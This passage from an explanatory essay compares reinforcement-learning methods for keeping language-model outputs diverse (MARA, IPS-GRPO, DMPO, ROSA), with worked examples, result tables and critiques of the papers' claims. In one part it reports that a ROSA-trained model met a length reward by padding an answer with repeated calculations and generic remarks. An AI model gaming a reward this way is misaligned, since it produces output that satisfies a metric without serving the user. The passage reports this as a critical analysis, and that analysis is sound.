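These are large gains, but the method is sensitive to its settings. On causal graphs, the share ranged from 17.6% to 43.9% across 15 combinations of group size and ε, and the main result uses the best combination. With ε = 0.2, the share was 43.9% for a group size of 16, 25.6% for 32, and 42.2% for 64.

The method also needs a way to tell when two responses have the same outcome, which is easy when the outcome is a number or a graph. But if 16 essays are all worded differently and each counts as its own outcome, every reward is multiplied by 16, and GRPO's normalisation cancels the change.

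### Reward augmentation

GX-Chen and colleagues keep the KL penalty and change the rewards so that the Gibbs target itself is diverse. Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), works as follows:

1. Set a threshold τ for a good answer.
2. In each batch, find the good answer z that has the highest probability under the reference policy. This is the anchor.
3. Replace the reward of every good answer y with r(z) + β( log π₀(z) − log π₀(y) ).
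4. Leave the other rewards unchanged and train as usual.

In the Gibbs target, the new reward cancels the factor π₀(y), so every good answer has the same probability as the anchor. In the example with reference probabilities of 30% and 2%, and β = 0.001, a bonus of just 0.0027 makes the rarer answer as likely as the common one.

MARA treats all answers above the threshold τ as equally good, so the result depends on τ. In the three-response problem with c = 0.8, equal weights and a uniform reference, a threshold of 0.5 makes A, B and C equally likely. With a threshold of 0.6, only C counts as good. MARA also equalises the probabilities of complete texts, not ideas, so if one idea has 35 good wordings and another has seven, the first will still be five times as common.

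In the simplest test, a 3-billion-parameter model received a reward of 1 for answering either "1" or "2". With ordinary training, all but one run ended up giving only one of the answers, usually "1". With MARA, many runs gave both about equally often. Because the rewards were equal, the Gibbs target should have preserved the starting ratio between the answers, so it cannot fully explain the collapse unless the starting model already had a very strong preference. The feedback that Sinha and colleagues describe may have contributed.

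The next experiment trained Qwen3-1.7B on open-ended requests. A reward model not used in training scored the answers. RLOO is a method like GRPO that uses the average reward of the other responses as its baseline.

| Model | Reward | Distinct kinds of answer | Semantic diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.17 | 4.01 | 0.220 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 3.96 | 0.193 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 3.88 | 0.192 |
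| MARA, reverse KL | 1.45 | 4.14 | 0.186 |
| MARA, forward KL | 1.60 | 4.62 | 0.193 |

MARA clearly improved the reward. The evidence that it increased diversity is weaker, because the counts of distinct answers have standard errors of about 0.25 and semantic diversity did not improve on GRPO or RLOO.

MARA and inverse probability scaling (IPS-GRPO) have also been tested in drug discovery, where a model proposes molecules and is scored on how many different good ones it finds. MARA raised this number from 6,569 to 6,834 on one task and from 5,433 to 5,635 on another, at the lower of two quality thresholds. IPS-GRPO raised it from 5,695 to 7,371 and from 1 to 1,478 on tasks with the same names. Both papers used REINVENT, a standard method, as the baseline. On the second task, REINVENT needed about 1,400 evaluations to find 100 good molecules in the MARA experiments, but failed to find that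 many in 5,000 evaluations in the IPS-GRPO experiments. The set-ups must therefore differ, and the jump from 1 to 1,478 may be due in large part to a weak baseline.

### Matching a distribution within each group

*Beyond Mode Collapse* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) returns to the reverse-KL explanation. It argues that methods such as GRPO implicitly minimise a reverse KL toward a target that depends on the rewards, and that a forward KL would preserve more solutions. But without an entropy bonus, that target puts all its probability on the highest-reward response, so minimising a forward KL toward it would also collapse the policy. The argument therefore supports GX-Chen and colleagues' explanation at least as well as the reverse-KL one.

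Distribution-Matching Policy Optimization (DMPO) adds a loss to GRPO that compares two distributions over the responses in a group. The target probability of response i is proportional to exp(rᵢ/α), where α is a temperature. The policy's probability for it is proportional to the exponential of its average log-probability per token. DMPO minimises the squared difference between the two distributions instead of the forward KL, because the gradient of the forward KL can become extremely large when the policy's probability is close to zero. For four responses with rewards 1, 1, 0 and 0 and α = 1, the target is 37% for each correct response and 13% for each wrong one.

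Averaging log-probability over tokens keeps long responses from getting tiny shares, but it also makes the shares reflect less closely how often the policy gives each response. If two 400-token responses differ by 0.01 in average log-probability, their shares differ by only about 1%, even though the policy is about 55 times as likely to give one as the other. DMPO also cannot preserve a kind of answer that is missing from the group.

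Li and colleagues tested DMPO on ten hard optimisation problems, such as finding a short route through many cities. Compared with GRPO, DMPO raised solution quality, measured against a conventional solver, from 40.1% to 43.9% on text versions of the problems and from 38.4% to 43.1% on image versions. It also raised average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks from 42.5% to 44.5%. None of these figures measures diversity, and the policy's entropy was lower with DMPO than with GRPO. DMPO may help for a reason other than diversity, such as preventing responses from becoming very short, as they tended to with GRPO.

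### Several rewards and several attempts

MARA, inverse probability scaling and DMPO all start with one reward. GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning*, start with several and argue that diversity is a sensible response to not knowing which one applies. Their method is called Randomized Objectives, Set Actions (ROSA). The designer specifies a distribution over reward functions, giving reward Rₖ the probability αₖ. For each prompt, the policy writes n independent responses, and each reward function counts only the best of them:

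J(π) = E[ Σₖ αₖ maxᵢ Rₖ(yᵢ) ].

With one response (n = 1), ROSA is an ordinary weighted sum. With a single reward function, it is the standard objective for picking the best of n responses, which always has a deterministic optimum. ROSA can have a randomised optimum because it combines several rewards with several responses.

To train the policy, ROSA gives response i the credit

Σₖ αₖ ( maxⱼ Rₖ(yⱼ) − max over j ≠ i of Rₖ(yⱼ) ).

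A response's credit is the amount by which the group's score would fall without that response. Multiplying each response's credit by the gradient of its log-probability and summing the results gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient of J. The number of reward functions can be infinite, because each update only requires sampling a few of them.

Suppose n = 2, reward 1 gives 1 to A and 0 to everything else, reward 2 does the same for B, and the rewards' probabilities are 0.7 and 0.3. If the policy writes one A and one B, A gets 0.7 credit and B gets 0.3. If it writes A twice or B twice, each copy gets zero credit, because removing either one would not lower the score.

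If the policy gives A with probability p and B otherwise, a sampled A receives an average credit of 0.7(1 − p), and a sampled B receives 0.3p. The two credits are equal at p = 0.7, so the optimal policy gives A 70% of the time and B 30%. The expected score for the better of two responses is then 0.79, compared with 0.7 for a policy that always gives A.

### Whether the diversity is free

In this example, ROSA lowers expected reward, although GX-Chen and colleagues write that it provides diversity "without sacrificing expected reward". A single response from the optimal policy earns 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 on average, while "always A" earns 0.7.

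The claim is true when the rewards are equally probable. GX-Chen and colleagues prove that, for m equally probable rewards that each give 1 to a different response, the only optimal policy gives each of those responses probability 1/m, for any n of at least 2. Every mixture of those responses earns 1/m on average, so spreading probability across them doesn't lower the average reward. More generally, diversity doesn't lower the average reward when all the responses in the mixture tie for the highest average reward.

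For unequal probabilities, they prove that the optimal policy gives the favourite response of reward i with probability

pᵢ = 1 − (k − 1) αᵢ^(−1/(n−1)) / Σⱼ αⱼ^(−1/(n−1)),

where the sum covers the k most probable rewards, and k is the largest number for which all these probabilities are positive. The table applies the formula to three cases.

| Reward probabilities | Optimal policy, n = 2 | Optimal policy, n = 8 | Average reward of one response, n = 2 / n = 8 | Always the favourite |
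|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.7, 0.3 | 0.70, 0.30 | 0.53, 0.47 | 0.58 / 0.51 | 0.70 |
| 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.67, 0.33, 0 | 0.41, 0.35, 0.24 | 0.50 / 0.38 | 0.60 |

The policy's probabilities match the designer's only in special cases, such as two rewards with n = 2. In the last row, a reward with a 10% probability has no influence when n = 2 but more than twice its 10% share when n = 8. The number of samples, n, is therefore part of the objective.

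There is a simple reason for this when all rewards are 0 or 1. If Jₖ is the chance that one response satisfies reward k, the chance that at least one of n responses does so is 1 − (1 − Jₖ)ⁿ. ROSA therefore maximises

Σₖ αₖ [ 1 − (1 − Jₖ)ⁿ ],

which is a scalarised expected return. As n grows, it approaches the max-min rule, because the source with the lowest Jₖ contributes most of the remaining loss. GX-Chen and colleagues object that scalarised expected returns are hard to optimise without bias. For 0-or-1 rewards, ROSA can be seen as a member of that family for which unbiased estimates are easy to get.

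A large n also slows training. Once nearly every group contains a success for every reward, removing one response rarely changes the maximum, so most credits are zero. GX-Chen and colleagues suggest keeping n below twice the number of rewards. They also test a version that replaces the maximum with a weighted average favouring the higher scores, so that more responses get a non-zero credit.

### Experiments with ROSA

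In the first test, a small network read three whole numbers and wrote five more. One reward gave 1 if all five had the same parity (odd or even) as the last number in the prompt, −1 if all had the opposite parity, and 0 otherwise. The other reward was the negative of the first. The two average to zero for every response, so the network learned nothing from ordinary training. With ROSA, it learned to write five numbers of the same parity and satisfied each reward about half the time.

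A larger experiment trained Gemma 2 2B, a language model, on mathematics problems using four equally probable rewards. Each reward required a correct answer in a different length range, with the shortest under 400 characters and the longest over 4,000. Ordinary training mostly produced answers between 400 and 1,600 characters. ROSA produced answers in all four ranges and solved about as many problems overall.

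The published examples show that this kind of diversity is not always useful. Asked to simplify (1 + 2i)6 − 3i, the ROSA model gave one answer of 196 characters and another of 4,245, which repeated the calculation several times and added general remarks about complex numbers. The model had learned to satisfy a reward for length, which did not require a better explanation.

In two further experiments, the rewards were uncertain measurements of one goal. In a simulated problem with six reward functions, ROSA covered the best actions for all six. Ordinary training with a small entropy bonus settled on actions favored by the most heavily weighted rewards, and a large bonus also made many bad actions common. In the other experiment, eight judges graded each mathematics answer, but only six, three or one of them had the correct solution, depending on the setup. ROSA was more robust to unreliable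 judges than ordinary training and two cautious methods, one of which used the lowest of the eight grades. It also did better on the 2025 AIME contest when a problem counted as solved if at least one of several attempts was correct.

That measure resembles ROSA's own objective, and a user who reads only one answer may prefer a different policy. Suppose six judges agree on a solution and the other two each name a different one. With n = 8, the optimal ROSA policy gives the majority's solution only 44% of the time. Ordinary training on the average grade would push the policy toward giving it every time. Variety helps if someone can check the answers, for example by running a program or testing a molecule, but otherwise it mostly adds mistakes.

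### When a mixture is better than a compromise

ROSA sometimes still produces compromises. With two equally probable sources, n = 2 and c of at least 0.5, the optimal policy for the three-response problem gives A and B with probability 1 − c each and C the rest of the time. For c = 0.8, this is 20% A, 20% B and 60% C. For each source, the better of two responses has an average reward of 0.84, compared with 0.8 for always giving C, but a single response has an average reward of only 0.68. For c = 0.4, the optimal policy gives A and B with equal probability, and a single response has an average reward of 0.5, the highest possible.

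The gain from 0.8 to 0.84 is real if the two sources are two possible tastes of one user who sees both responses and picks one, or two people who can each take the response they prefer. But if the two people must share one response, ROSA counts a benefit they cannot get. Given A and B, it credits each person with their favourite, although at least one of them will have to accept the other response. The farmers and residents around a reservoir are in this position, so they should use a good compromise every time if one is available.

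If the only compromise is a poor one, a mixture works better for shared decisions that recur than for one-off decisions. The mixture must also apply to whole behaviours. A racing driver can pass an obstacle on the left on one lap and on the right on the next, but must commit to one side before reaching it.
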